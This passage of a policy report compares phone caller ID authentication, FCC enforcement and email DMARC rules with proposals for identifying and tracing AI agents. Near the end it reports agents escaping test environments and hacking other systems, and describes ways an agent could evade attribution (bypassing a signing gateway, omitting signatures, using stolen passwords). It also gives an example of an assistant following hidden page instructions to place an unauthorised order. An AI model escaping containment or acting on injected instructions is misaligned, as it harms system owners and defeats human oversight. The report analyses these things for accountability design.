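The carrier would repeat the checks before renewing the contract and whenever it learned something new about the reseller. The rules would take effect at least a year after publication, and the carrier would have to review its existing partners within six months of that date.

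The FCC moved in this direction mainly because identifying a bad company hadn't led its business partners to drop it. The National Consumer Law Center described the case of SK Teleco, whose partners kept carrying its scam calls despite repeated notices about them. The FCC believes that some companies skip even the most basic checks for the sake of revenue. A carrier that earns money from a partner's calls may prefer to ignore the evidence a signature provides about that partner.

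Examining companies' owners is also much more practical than examining callers' motives, because there are far fewer companies than callers. The United States had 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024, and the database listed 10,872 companies in April 2026. Each company takes calls directly from only a few of the others. The bad companies also seem to be few. ZipDX attributed 90% of the problem calls it analysed to 45 carriers.

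Still, most of the five steps concern documents. A reseller may give an explanation in place of any item it can't produce, and a determined fraudster can rent a real office and recruit a respectable-looking director. The FCC expects only that the checks will make it more expensive to look legitimate and more likely that somebody notices a deception later. Noticing it later depends on the monitoring, the step a carrier has least reason to do well when the customer is profitable. The FCC also acknowledges a risk in having thousands of companies collect one another's bank details and passports.

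### Writing the attestation levels into law

The same proposal would turn the industry's definitions of A, B and C into federal rules. The FCC would accept two kinds of proof that a customer has the right to a number, instead of leaving each company to decide what counts. Either the signing company assigned the number itself, or the company that assigned it issued a delegate certificate showing that the holder may use it.

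The call centre that rings patients on the clinic's behalf now gets only a B for its calls. It could get an A by showing a delegate certificate for the clinic's number, if the company that assigned the number issued one. The FCC proposes to accept these certificates from resellers and asks whether to accept them from ordinary businesses too. It would not accept a customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, which was all that Lingo Telecom had when it gave the fake Biden calls an A.

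A company would also have to meet the FCC's rules on knowing its customers before giving a call an A or B attestation. Resellers would have to choose the attestation level for their own customers' calls, since they are the ones who deal with the caller. In 2024 the FCC declined requests from USTelecom, CTIA and Numeracle to define "customer" as the person or business making the call, but it now wants to achieve much the same result through these requirements.

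The FCC itself points out a problem with that route. The company that puts the call onto the network might have to sign an A attestation chosen by a reseller, without knowing whether the caller has any right to the number. The recipient would see that company's signature even though it had checked nothing. The FCC suggests that resellers might sign with their own certificates, which would at least identify the company responsible if the A turned out to be false.

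The FCC also asks whether stricter rules would make attestations reliable enough that it could ban phone companies from blocking A-level calls or labelling them as spam. A ban would protect honest callers from mistakes, but it calls for caution because it would also make a false A-level attestation far more valuable to scammers.

The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted any of these proposals yet. It has acted on who gets phone numbers in the first place. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers, citing both scam calls and espionage, as reported by Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

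### What Gmail and Yahoo demanded

No law requires private companies to authenticate their email the way the TRACED Act requires phone companies to sign calls. Google and Yahoo announced their own requirements in October 2023 and began applying them in February 2024. Google's strictest rules apply to anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy (a policy of "none" is enough), and align the visible address with SPF or DKIM. They must also offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live addresses in May 2025.

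Google later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop. The figure comes from the company that made the rule, and it doesn't separate genuine senders who started authenticating from those who stopped sending, or from spammers who set up SPF and DKIM for their own domains. Even so, few regulators can show a change that large within a year.

The 2024 rules had a much weaker effect on DMARC policies. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin analysed the DNS records of the million most popular domains on 18 July 2026. The number publishing DMARC had jumped after the rules and stood at 458,467. Only 46.9% of those domains had a policy of quarantine or reject that covered all failing mail, down 0.44 percentage points from a month earlier.

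A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that owners are weakening their policies, because each new domain with a policy of none pulls it down. The records themselves are more revealing. The most common one contains only a version label and a policy:

`v=DMARC1; p=none;`

This exact text appears at 58,064 domains, and another 32,682 omit only the last semicolon. Together they make up a fifth of all domains with DMARC. Their owners ask receivers to do nothing about forged mail. They also give no address for reports, so they can't use the record to find forgotten senders and prepare for a stricter policy. Many of them probably copied it to satisfy a checklist.

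Berezin, who runs the measurements at a marketing firm, says that such a record "protects nobody". That is true of the record alone, but Gmail also requires bulk senders to pass an aligned check before it accepts their mail. Once nearly all genuine bulk mail passes, Gmail can treat a failure as more suspicious, whatever policy the owner has published. This mostly benefits Gmail and its users. A small mail provider that relies on the published policy learns only that the owner has no preference.

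Google had good reason not to require a DMARC policy of reject, which can cause genuine mail sent through a mailing list to be lost. It asked instead for measures that its own filters could use and that senders could set up quickly. A dominant receiver will generally set requirements this way, and its needs may differ from everyone else's.

### One large receiver in the stuck market

The invented phone market described earlier shows why a single receiver can have so much effect. Signing there was worth up to £10,000 a year and cost £1,000, £3,000, £4,500 or £9,000, depending on the company. Adoption stalled at 20%.

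Now suppose one receiver takes 30% of all calls and always checks signatures. The others still check only in proportion to the signing they saw the year before.

| Year | Receivers that check, by share of calls | What signing is worth | Companies that sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% + (70% × 20%) = 44% | £4,400 | 50% |
| 2 | 30% + (70% × 50%) = 65% | £6,500 | 80% |
| 3 | 30% + (70% × 80%) = 86% | £8,600 | 80% |

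The large receiver can start adoption without any law, but it can't bring in the last fifth of companies, which would still lose £400 a year by signing. A regulator could bring them in with fairly light enforcement, because a 5% yearly chance of a £10,000 fine costs a company £500 on average, more than it would lose by signing.

The two kinds of mandate therefore work best at different stages. But the model includes only one form of signing, which always takes the same effort. Email senders could choose between a policy of "none", which takes almost no work, and a policy of "reject", which can take months of work. Google's rule accepted "none", and most of the senders that newly published a policy chose it.

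### When the order was to reject

The US government did once require DMARC's strictest policy, reject. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to publish DMARC records and set up reports, and a year to move their domains to reject. By the deadline about three quarters of the domains had done so, according to Agari, an email-security firm.

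That is far above the 46.9% of publishing domains that enforce any policy today, and the agencies got there in a year. The order required reports first and rejection later, which is the sequence domain owners need. Circumstances were also unusually favourable. The department had a list of the domains and the authority to instruct their owners, and many government domains send little or no mail, which makes reject an easy choice. A government can't give the same order to every small business with a website, but it could give it to banks or to its own suppliers, whose customers are more attractive to scammers.

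### Canada, France and the United Kingdom

Other governments reached different conclusions about how to handle spoofed calls. Canada followed the United States closely. From 30 November 2021, its regulator, the CRTC, required phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate calls on their IP networks.

France went further than the United States, where phone companies are still allowed to deliver unsigned calls. A French law of July 2020 requires phone companies to authenticate French numbers and to cut off calls whose numbers they can't authenticate. Companies began applying it in October 2024, starting with calls that show landline numbers. The law gives every company in the chain an immediate reason to sign calls, because companies earn nothing from unsigned ones. But a fault in one company's signing software can also block genuine calls, which may help explain why France took four years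 to begin.

The UK regulator, Ofcom, consulted on signed caller ID in 2023 and decided in February 2024 not to go ahead for the time being. Britain was still replacing its old telephone network, and Ofcom expected the system to be costly and slow to build. It preferred simpler measures, such as having phone companies block calls from abroad that show UK landline numbers without good reason. A phone company can do this without certificates by checking where a call enters the country. The rule doesn't stop fraudsters who spoof numbers from inside Britain, or who rent a UK number and show it as their real caller ID.

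Nobody seems to have compared fraud losses in these countries in a way that isolates the effect of signed caller ID. But Ofcom had several years of American experience to study when it made its decision, and it didn't find the case compelling.

### Trust across borders

A signature is useful abroad only if the recipient's country trusts the authority behind it. So far this works between the United States and Canada, under an arrangement they made. The STI-GA, which governs US certificates, spent 2025 defining how to automate checks on US calls to Canada and other countries. It will consider connecting with other national authorities, but it reviews their policies first, and it has hired an outside firm to run background checks on the people behind each authority.

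Twenty countries would need 190 pairwise agreements (20 × 19 ÷ 2), but with a shared list of trusted authorities, each country would need to join only once. *Lessons Learned from Certificate Governance for Telephone Numbers* (Wendt, 2026) reports that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that assigns country codes, is working on such a list. Each country would keep authority over its own numbers, and the ITU group that oversees country codes would also oversee the list.

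The drawback of a shared list is that every member would rely on all the others' vetting. If one country's authority gave certificates to anyone who paid, its companies' signatures would still verify in every member country. The US authority's background checks are slow, but they let it refuse a partner it doesn't trust. A shared list would need a way to suspend a member, which governments rarely find easy to agree on.

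Even within one country's system, the signer may be abroad. The US authority decided in 2025 that foreign companies may hold US certificates if they use them only for calls from US numbers. The decision keeps legitimate foreign companies in the system, but a US regulator may have little power over them beyond cutting them off.

### Wendt's case for copying the telephone

Wendt gave that account of the ITU's work in a talk in Geneva on 31 March 2026 about lessons from telephone certificates for AI agents. Wendt helped write the standards for the caller ID token and is a vice-president at Somos, which administers North America's telephone numbers and sells identity services. In the talk, Wendt recommends a model in which a number registry is one layer of trust, so Somos would gain if others adopted it.

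The argument starts from the premise that a certificate means little unless somebody can punish its holder: "If no one can revoke it, it is just a token." Punishment requires a jurisdiction, because prosecutors and licensing bodies have power only within their own. A phone number's country code shows which jurisdiction's rules apply. Each signed call depends on a chain from the system's administrator through the certificate authority to a licensed phone company and the number registry, and a gap anywhere in it gives fraudsters a way in.

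Wendt draws several recommendations for agents from this. Each agent's credential should lead back to an accountable person or company and show which jurisdiction applies. The right to act should need separate proof, just as holding a phone number is separate from the right to sign calls. Public logs should show who received credentials, and an international body should anchor the system from the start, so that countries don't have to connect their systems afterwards. Wendt thinks this is urgent because AI agents can now do fraud work that used to need many people, at lower cost and around the clock. Criminal gangs, for example, hold workers captive in compounds to run scams.

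The separation of identity from permission is sound, and the delegation chains described earlier support it. The jurisdiction argument is harder to apply to AI agents. A traveller in Leeds might use an assistant run by an Irish company, built on an American model and hosted in Finland. An ID could name any of the four countries, and Wendt doesn't say in the slides which to choose. The operator's country seems the most practical, because a court there has jurisdiction over the company that signs the requests. But operators can choose where to set up, and dishonest ones would look for a country with few checks.

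American experience also shows that a system can have all of these layers and still let a scammer's calls through with an A-level attestation. Regulators had the power to punish the companies that signed those calls. The main thing missing was the will to use the evidence, among business partners as much as among regulators.

Wendt closes with a more limited claim, recommending the telephone model as a reference "at minimum for communications-channel interactions" and only "potentially" for anything broader. The narrower claim is easy to accept because an agent that phones people already needs a phone number, so the existing rules, with all their faults, cover its calls. An agent that buys train tickets on a website, however, needs neither a number nor a licence.

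### What governments and card networks ask of agents

No government seems to require AI agents to carry an ID that a website can check. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that provides an AI system that deals directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This protects people talking to an AI, but it doesn't require an agent visiting a railway's server to disclose who operates it or who it is buying for. California's law on bots, in force since 2019, is narrower still. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

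In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which recommends giving each agent an identity that its organisation can link to a responsible person or department. In the United States, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project that would demonstrate existing identity standards on agents but create no obligations. In the NIST concept paper described earlier, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, they also asked companies about keeping records that nobody can later deny and about limiting the damage from hidden instructions.

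Card networks can act sooner, because banks and merchants accept their rules by contract. Visa already approves the agents in its directory, although merchants can still sell to agents outside it. Shifting liability would put more pressure on merchants. In October 2015 the US card networks moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud onto whichever party, the merchant or the bank, hadn't adopted chip cards. They could likewise make a merchant bear the loss on a disputed agent purchase if it accepted the order without proof of the buyer's consent. Merchants would then have a reason to check the proof itself, because they would still bear the loss if a signature didn't show consent.

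### Who could play Gmail's part

Gmail could impose its rules because senders badly wanted to reach its users, it had no commercial reason to keep genuine mail out, and it could refuse messages automatically. No company is in quite the same position with AI agents.

Amazon has the customers, but it would rather keep rival shopping agents away. If Amazon required agents to sign, most operators would think it was asking them to help block their own agents.

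Cloudflare is a closer match. It handles traffic for many websites and could start asking for signatures at all of them at once, much as it began blocking AI crawlers by default. It also helped design the signing methods. But it sells bot-blocking, and each website's owner decides whom to admit. If Cloudflare required signatures and its customers used them to turn agents away, operators would have more reason to hide their agents, as the earlier threshold model predicts. It would do better to offer something in return, such as a guarantee that a signed agent acting for a user gets at least the access an anonymous visitor gets.

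The card networks want purchases to go through, so their interests are closest to Gmail's. But their power begins at checkout, so they can't do much about an agent that scrapes pages, posts reviews or fills in a government form.

Dominant receivers can impose mandates because so much mail is concentrated with them, but that concentration also creates risks. Google and Microsoft now receive mail for 38.6% of the domains that Berezin examined, while the share running their own mail servers has halved since 2016, to 22.4%. The 38.6% figure understates the two companies' share of consumer mailboxes, because gmail.com counts as one domain however many people use it. A mistake in one company's filter can stop a small firm's mail from reaching a large part of its customers. Agents would face the same risk if one firm decided which signatures were accepted.

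### What a rule should count

The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) is useful for thinking about empty compliance. In September the FCC asked for advice on publishing ratings of phone companies that would go beyond an "administrative checklist". It distinguishes measures of conduct, such as whether a company signs its calls or answers investigators, from measures of outcome, such as how many illegal robocalls reach its customers. The scorecard would also count how often a company blocks legitimate calls, since a company could otherwise score well by blocking nearly all calls.

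Most of the rules above require specific actions rather than results. The TRACED Act required companies to deploy a system, and Google asked senders for a DMARC record. Regulators like such rules because compliance is easy to check, but companies can comply without achieving much. The exception is Google's limit on spam reports, which a sender can't meet by copying a line of text from a website.

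A rule for agents could set a similar limit, for instance by requiring that no more than 0.3% of an operator's orders in any month end in a complaint that the buyer never authorised them. But outcome measures are unfair to small operators, because chance affects their monthly rates more. An operator with 1,000 orders a month and a true rate of 0.1% would average one complaint a month, but it would get four or more, and so break the limit, in about 2% of months. Over a year, it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of breaking the limit at least once. An operator with a million orders a month and the same true rate would practically never break it. The limit would have to apply over a longer period for small operators, or allow for chance in some other way.

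Complaints also arrive late, and many people never make one. It is more direct to test whether what the credential certifies is true. A regulator could open accounts with phone companies, place calls from numbers it has no right to use, and publish how many of those calls got an A. For agents, a card network could place test orders that exceed the buyer's recorded limit and count how many merchants accept them. It could also pick genuine orders at random and ask the operator to produce the buyer's permission within a day. An operator that signs every request but can't say who asked for it would rightly fail.

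## Tracing offenders, revoking credentials and who is shut out

When an illegal call gets past the signatures and blocking software, someone has to identify the company that let it onto the network and stop that company from doing it again. American investigators now trace calls routinely, but keeping offenders out has proved harder because a company that is removed can often return under another name.

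### Following one call back

In the United States, the Industry Traceback Group (ITG), which the trade association USTelecom runs, traces suspected illegal calls. Suppose a patient hears a recorded message that shows the clinic's number and asks for card details, and that four phone companies handled the call. The ITG works backwards:

1. It sends the time of the call and both phone numbers to the patient's phone company.
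2. That company finds the call in its records and names the company that handed it over.
3. The ITG sends the same details to the company just named, which names the one before it, and so on.
4. The last company replies that the call came from its own customer or from abroad, and the ITG asks it to stop sending such calls.

USTelecom's *For Providers* explains that the law requires companies to reply to traceback requests, which they do through a secure portal. Crexendo's *How To Respond to an ITG Traceback Request* describes how the phone company's engineers search the call records and check whether the calling number belongs to Crexendo or a partner. Other staff then file the answer. Tracing works even when the displayed number is spoofed, because each company still knows which company passed it the call.

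According to the FCC, the ITG traced a set of suspect calls to a phone company called Belthrough, which confirmed that it had carried them and named the company they came from. But Belthrough never answered the FCC's own notice about illegal traffic, and in March 2026 the FCC removed it from the Robocall Mitigation Database.

A 2023 FCC rule gives every domestic phone company 24 hours to answer a traceback request, and that period doesn't start outside business hours. If a call passed through four companies and each takes the full day, the ITG needs four working days to reach the origin. A signature can cut this to one day because it identifies the company that signed the call, so the ITG can ask that company first. It also lets investigators bypass an intermediate company that keeps replying "not found", a response common enough that TransNexus lists it as a type of non-cooperation.

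Nobody seems to have published how long tracebacks take. The STI-GA reports that signatures make them faster but gives no figure, and in July 2026 the FCC was still asking the public how long a typical one lasts. Signatures save no time when an old network has dropped them, and they save less when a gateway company signed the call at level C, because the signature then identifies only the gateway. Even after a correct level A signature identifies the phone company, that company still has to look up its customer.

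By mid-2025 the ITG had led more than 25,000 tracebacks, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), which takes the figure from USTelecom's case for keeping the job. This is a tiny sample of the billions of robocalls Americans receive each month, and USTelecom warns that the ITG can't run every traceback requested. But the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025), a group of 51 attorneys general, notes that each traced call represents a campaign of potentially hundreds of thousands of near-identical calls. If all of them entered the network through one company, a single traceback is enough to identify it, but if the scammer spread them evenly over ten companies, a single traceback identifies the company that let in only a tenth of them.

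Some companies reply that the people they called had agreed to be called. If the evidence is good, the ITG normally leaves the call out of the company's record, but the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Consent Challenges for ITG* describes such cases as rare. Companies often claim consent for calls to honeypots, which are numbers that investigators keep to attract illegal callers.

### A few companies and many illegal calls

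In the ZipDX analysis mentioned earlier, which the FCC cites, 25 carriers were behind 80% of the illegal calls, averaging 3.2% each. The next 20 bring the total to 90% but average only 0.5% each. Twenty-five is about 0.2% of the number of companies in the database. A regulator with a small staff would do best to pursue those 25 carriers first, and their business partners could cut them off without waiting for a regulator.

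ZipDX's monitoring tool mostly captures high-volume campaigns, and mostly calls to numbers on the national Do Not Call list, so the figures can't show whether fraudsters who dial people individually are equally concentrated.

Large carriers are a further difficulty. Since 2019 the ITG has sent 9,712 notices to Inteliquent, 7,265 to Lumen, 5,662 to Peerless and 3,060 to Bandwidth, according to the California Attorney General's *Is it a Bird or a Plane?* (2025). A notice means that a suspected illegal call passed through the company, so companies that carry many calls tend to receive many notices. Bandwidth was the point of entry, or the next company after the originating one, for just over 24% of the traffic in its notices. Google, T-Mobile and Vonage were among the companies that passed suspect calls to Bandwidth in the second half of 2025.

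The FCC has proposed "repeated appearance in tracebacks" as a ground for removal from the database. If it counted appearances without regard to a carrier's size, the biggest carriers would qualify for removal first, and removing one would stop many lawful calls. A fairer test would consider what share of a carrier's traffic is illegal and what the carrier did after each notice. The attorneys general have a reasonable complaint about Bandwidth's response to notices, because they had first contacted the company about its traffic by August 2022, and it received 2,319 of its notices after that.

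Pressure on smaller companies seems to have worked better. The attorneys general wrote to 37 of them in August 2025. By December, 13 had been removed from the database, 19 had stopped appearing in tracebacks, and at least four had dropped risky customers. The California Attorney General infers that the 19 stopped carrying suspect calls. Some probably did, but the ITG traces only a sample of calls, and a company also stops appearing if its owners start again under a new name.

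### Removal from the database, and the way back in

When a company loses its filing in the database, its business partners have two business days to stop accepting its calls. Removal is a powerful sanction because it doesn't require the offender's cooperation.

Getting into the register is much easier. A company files its business details and a plan for limiting illegal calls, and the FCC generally finds any problems afterwards. One company submitted a tax document instead of a plan, and another gave the personal details of an unrelated person. The FCC has removed more than 1,400 filings since January 2025, nearly all in two orders that August covering 1,388 companies that had left out required information. Those removals don't show that the companies were robocallers.

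Offenders also return under new names. In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. All three shared the same staff, internet addresses and customers. The FCC now suspects that some people submit dummy filings for companies that don't yet operate, so that a removed company can resume under a name already in the database.

In a simple model, an offender that operates for T months before each removal and needs R months to return is active for T / (T + R) of the time.

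| Months before removal | Months to return | Share of time in business |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 33% |

Catching offenders twice as fast barely helps if they are back within a month. Making the return take six months helps a good deal more, even if investigators are no faster. (The model assumes that the illegal calls stop while the company is out. In practice its customers may simply move to another company.)

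Much of what the FCC proposed in July 2026 would lengthen R. A filing would not count until the FCC had accepted and published it, and staff could hold back any that seemed to come from a removed company. To spot these, they might compare addresses, phone numbers, owners and the wording of the plans. The FCC also asks whether to bar individuals as well as companies, and whether to require a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. An offender would need a new letter for each new name. To shorten T, the FCC would cut the time a company has to answer a serious charge from ten days to five, and it asks whether to remove companies without a prior hearing in the worst cases.

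The bank's promise looks like the most useful of these, because a bank that may have to pay has its own reason to check the applicant. The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted any of the proposals yet.

### Seven revoked tokens

A company needs a filing to hold the token that lets it get signing certificates, so a company that loses its filing should also lose its token. In December 2024 the FCC issued an order aimed at more than 2,000 filings. The STI-GA compared them with its own list of approved companies and found 52 possible matches. By the end of 2025, seven companies had lost their tokens because they no longer had filings.

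That is stronger than it sounds, because most of the 2,000 apparently had no token to lose. Some of the 52 had a second, valid filing under an affiliate's name, others had merged, and some quickly corrected their paperwork. The STI-GA deliberately moved slowly to avoid revoking a token by mistake. But a dishonest company can also hide behind affiliates and name changes, and the two registers offered no reliable way to tell whether two entries belonged to the same owner.

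In the same year, 99 companies lost their tokens for unpaid fees and another 99 for not supplying revenue data. Sixty of these 198 later paid or sent the data and got their tokens back. The STI-GA's annual report mentions no revocation for false attestation. A false A-level attestation is harder to prove than an unpaid bill because it takes an investigation and may lead to a dispute, so a body that revokes tokens only on clear evidence will mostly do so for administrative failures.

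### Who may have phone numbers

On 19 November 2026, the FCC acted at an earlier stage, the supply of numbers, by voting to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers, according to Mack (2026), *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. Internet calling companies that have or want direct access will need new national security certifications, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

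Controlling access to phone numbers makes sense, because a robocaller who rents real numbers can get a genuine A, the highest caller ID attestation. But many numbers reach their users through several layers of resellers, so a rule that covers only companies with direct access to numbers leaves resellers to police their own customers. In December 2025 the FCC was also asking how to reclaim numbers from companies whose authorisation it had already withdrawn.

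### What an agent's records would need to contain

Tracebacks work because neighbouring phone companies keep records of the same call and have to answer questions about it. AI agents have neither arrangement in general. Suppose the railway receives an order, signed by assistant.example, for a ticket in a stranger's name, and the traveller whose card paid for it complains. To connect the order with a principal and explain what happened, somebody would need these records:

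| Record | What it connects | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The signed request and its time | The order and the operator | The railway and the operator |
| The instance ID | The order and one session | The operator |
| The ID of any request that led to this one | One agent and the agent that called on it | Each company in the chain |
| The account, or a verified name | The session and a person or firm | The operator or an intermediary |
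| The instruction or signed mandate | The order and what the principal allowed | The operator, and ideally the principal |
| The model version, tools used and pages read | The order and its cause | The operator |

The railway sends the signature to the operator, which uses it to find the session. The log shows that the traveller asked for a ticket in their own name, that the assistant then opened a page containing hidden instructions, and that it placed the order a second later. Without a record of the pages the assistant read, the operator could trace the order only to the traveller's account, and the traveller would look like a fraudster or a liar. Attribution therefore requires more than linking an action to a principal.

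The operator holds most of the evidence and may be at fault itself. As a safeguard, it could send the railway a hash of the session record with each order. If the operator later produced an altered record, the hash wouldn't match. This would catch a record rewritten after the complaint, but not one that was false from the start. The operator has to keep the full record for as long as people can dispute the order, or the hash is useless.

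The phone rules are a sensible starting point for deciding who may identify the person behind an agent. The FCC, law enforcement and the ITG can demand an answer to a traceback, but the patient who received the call can't. Similarly, a railway needs an answer from the agent's operator to settle most complaints, but it doesn't need the traveller's name. If the answer isn't good enough, a court or regulator can ask for the name. Somebody would have to create the operator's duty to answer, because an agent ID doesn't create one.

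### How fast a credential can be withdrawn

Two business days may be tolerable for phone companies. An agent that sends one request a second would send 172,800 in 48 hours.

The easiest way to shorten this delay is to issue credentials that expire quickly. Suppose a website accepts a delegation token until it expires and never checks back with the issuer. At one request per second, a hijacked agent with a 24-hour token could make up to 86,400 requests after somebody notices the problem, compared with at most 300 with a five-minute token. But every legitimate agent would then need the issuer to be available every five minutes. The freeze on new phone approvals during the 2025 government shutdown did little harm to companies that were already signing calls, but an hour's failure at the issuer of five-minute tokens would stop every agent that relies on it.

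The effect of revocation also depends on what the issuer withdraws. If assistant.example removes its public key from its website, its signatures fail for all its users once other websites discard their stored copies of the key. Cancelling one delegation token stops only one traveller's agent. If that agent has already started others with their own tokens, the issuer has to find and cancel those too. This is a good reason to record which instance created which. None of this works against a dishonest operator that publishes its own key. Each website has to block that operator itself, as mail providers do with a scammer's domain.

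### The agents that left their test environments

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

The public attribution therefore depends on what the companies disclosed about their own agents. A developer is well placed to identify its own agent because it knows when a test ran, which model it used and, if it kept good logs, what commands the agent issued. The owner of a hacked system may see only an unfamiliar internet address, which may belong to another hacked machine.

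An ID would probably have helped those owners very little. If the developer's gateway signs an agent's requests, an agent that bypasses the gateway sends unsigned requests, which look like most other traffic. If the agent holds the key itself, it can leave the signature off. An attacker could also steal the key and make an intrusion look like the developer's work. If an agent breaks in with somebody else's password, the victim's records show a valid login under the wrong name. The password would keep working after the agent's ID was revoked, until someone changed it.

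IDs are more promising inside the developer's own systems. If every test run and every agent it starts has its own identifier, engineers can find the run that escaped, stop its other agents and list what it touched. Outsiders would gain more from something like a traceback. The owner of a hacked system would send the time, the addresses and a sample of the commands to the main developers, each of which would have to search its logs and reply within a day. Each developer would need a contact point and a duty to answer, but the traffic wouldn't need to be signed. A traceback wouldn't find an agent running on somebody's own computer, and a developer with poor logs could fail to find a match even if the agent had come from its systems.

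Knowing whose agents they were hasn't settled who is liable. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts such testing as research, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

### Privacy and anonymous use

Records that are more useful to investigators are also more useful to anyone who steals them or demands them without good reason. A phone company's record of a call contains two numbers and a time, but an agent's log can contain a whole conversation, in which a traveller might mention an illness or explain that they are leaving a violent partner.

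Operators can limit the harm without giving up attribution. They can store the link between an order and an account separately from the conversation, and delete the conversation sooner. They can also give the agent a different identifier at each website, so that a railway and a pharmacy can't combine what they know about one person. Investigators would then have to ask the operator to connect the identifiers, an extra step that slows them down but protects the user.

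Some people need an agent that nobody can trace to them, for instance to look for a refuge or to read about their legal rights before reporting an employer. If websites required an accountable principal for every page an agent reads, these people would be shut out or driven to agents that pose as ordinary browsers. The case for requiring a named party is much stronger when an agent spends money or signs a contract, though even then the website may not need to know the name. Allowing anonymous reading will let some scrapers through, but a website can limit how many pages they fetch without knowing who they are.

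### Wrongful removal

Offenders are rare, so even an accurate test for them will flag many innocent companies. Suppose 45 of 11,000 phone companies are offenders, and software that compares filings flags 95% of the offenders and 1% of the others. It would flag 43 offenders and 110 innocent companies, so 72% of the flagged companies would be innocent. The FCC itself asks about this danger, since legitimate companies may share an office, a supplier or a similar name. Such software is useful for choosing which filings a person should read, but it flags too many innocent companies to be a good way to remove filings automatically.

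Removal also harms people who had no part in the offence. If a clinic's phone company loses its filing, the clinic's ordinary calls stop going through two business days later, although other companies must still accept emergency calls. The FCC has only now proposed requiring removed companies to warn their customers. In March 2026 it provisionally reinstated some removed companies and ordered 35 of them to correct their filings. This suggests that a temporary suspension would have been enough for some, though it doesn't prove that the original removals were wrong.

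AI agents could create the same problem as in the clinic example. A traveller's assistant could stop working halfway through a trip because another customer of the same operator committed fraud. Revoking only the fraudulent session's credential avoids this, provided the operator cooperates. If it refuses, blocking the whole operator may be justified, but users should be notified where that is safe, and the operator should get a quick appeal.

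### Small operators

Fixed costs take up the largest share of revenue at the smallest companies. The STI-GA's $450 minimum fee is 0.45% of revenue for a company that takes in $100,000 a year and 0.0045% for one that takes in $10 million. The same is true of larger fixed costs, such as lawyers, audits and a bank's letter of credit.

The FCC asks whether to waive the letter of credit for companies that have operated for three years. A waiver would spare most honest companies the expense and leave it entirely to newcomers, who are the most likely to be fraudulent but also the most likely to compete with established firms. An entry requirement for agent operators would involve the same choice. A trading record can't distinguish a student who publishes a useful shopping agent from a new scammer, since neither has one.

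### How much authentication did to small mail servers

People often cite email as a warning here. Berezin found that the share of popular domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Google now holds 21.8% and Microsoft 16.8%, for a combined 38.6%. The next named provider has 1.9%.

Berezin's data record where domains receive mail, but SPF, DKIM and DMARC mainly burden those who send it. A firm can receive its mail at Google and send newsletters from its own server, or do the reverse. The data therefore can't show that firms moved to Google or Microsoft because the three standards are a nuisance to set up. Many would probably have moved even without DMARC, because running a mail server also means fighting spam, fixing security holes and keeping backups, and both companies sell mailboxes bundled with calendars and office software.

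The size of the fall is also a little uncertain, because the figures from before 2022 use a different list of popular sites. The method also counts some customers of outside security firms as running their own servers, so the true share of self-hosting is probably below 22.4%.

Authentication may still have contributed, mostly through what receivers do after the check. Berezin says that anyone who has tried to get mail accepted at scale from a new server knows how hard it is. Mail from such a server can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC on the first day and still land in spam folders, because the large providers have no history for the server. An open standard doesn't guarantee access if a few companies judge reputation by private rules. Agent operators should expect the same barrier even if signing remains free.

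### Should a few firms decide which agents to trust?

There is a reasonable case for letting a few firms vet agent operators. A small shop can't investigate thousands of them, and a company that filters traffic for many websites sees an attack on one in time to protect the rest. It can also withdraw its approval of an operator everywhere at once, which American phone regulators have struggled to do across two registers. An honest newcomer would have to prove itself to a few firms instead of every shop on the web.

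But the firm's mistakes also take effect on every website it guards at once. Suppose a firm that guards 40% of websites wrongly rejects 1% of 1,000 honest operators. Ten operators lose access to 40% of websites. If forty firms each guarded 1% of websites and independently made mistakes at the same rate, the average operator would still lose access to 0.4% of websites, but only about one in a thousand would lose more than 3%. Most operators could survive losses that small. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of having forty firms, because small firms tend to copy one another's blocklists, which would make their mistakes coincide.

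The likely gatekeepers have commercial interests, and any of them could also exclude a competitor and call it a security decision. Outsiders would find this hard to disprove if the firm kept its reasons private. A firm that checked every agent's credentials as they were used would also learn a great deal about where people shop.

Firms that publish opinions about operators seem much less dangerous than firms that decide whose agents are admitted. A website could take lists from several of them, ignore any it distrusted, and still let an agent that none of them had heard of do low-risk tasks. An operator removed from a list would need to know why and be able to appeal to somebody who didn't compete with it. Scammers would exploit the wait for an appeal, so where people are losing money, the firm should be able to suspend an operator immediately, with the appeal heard afterwards.
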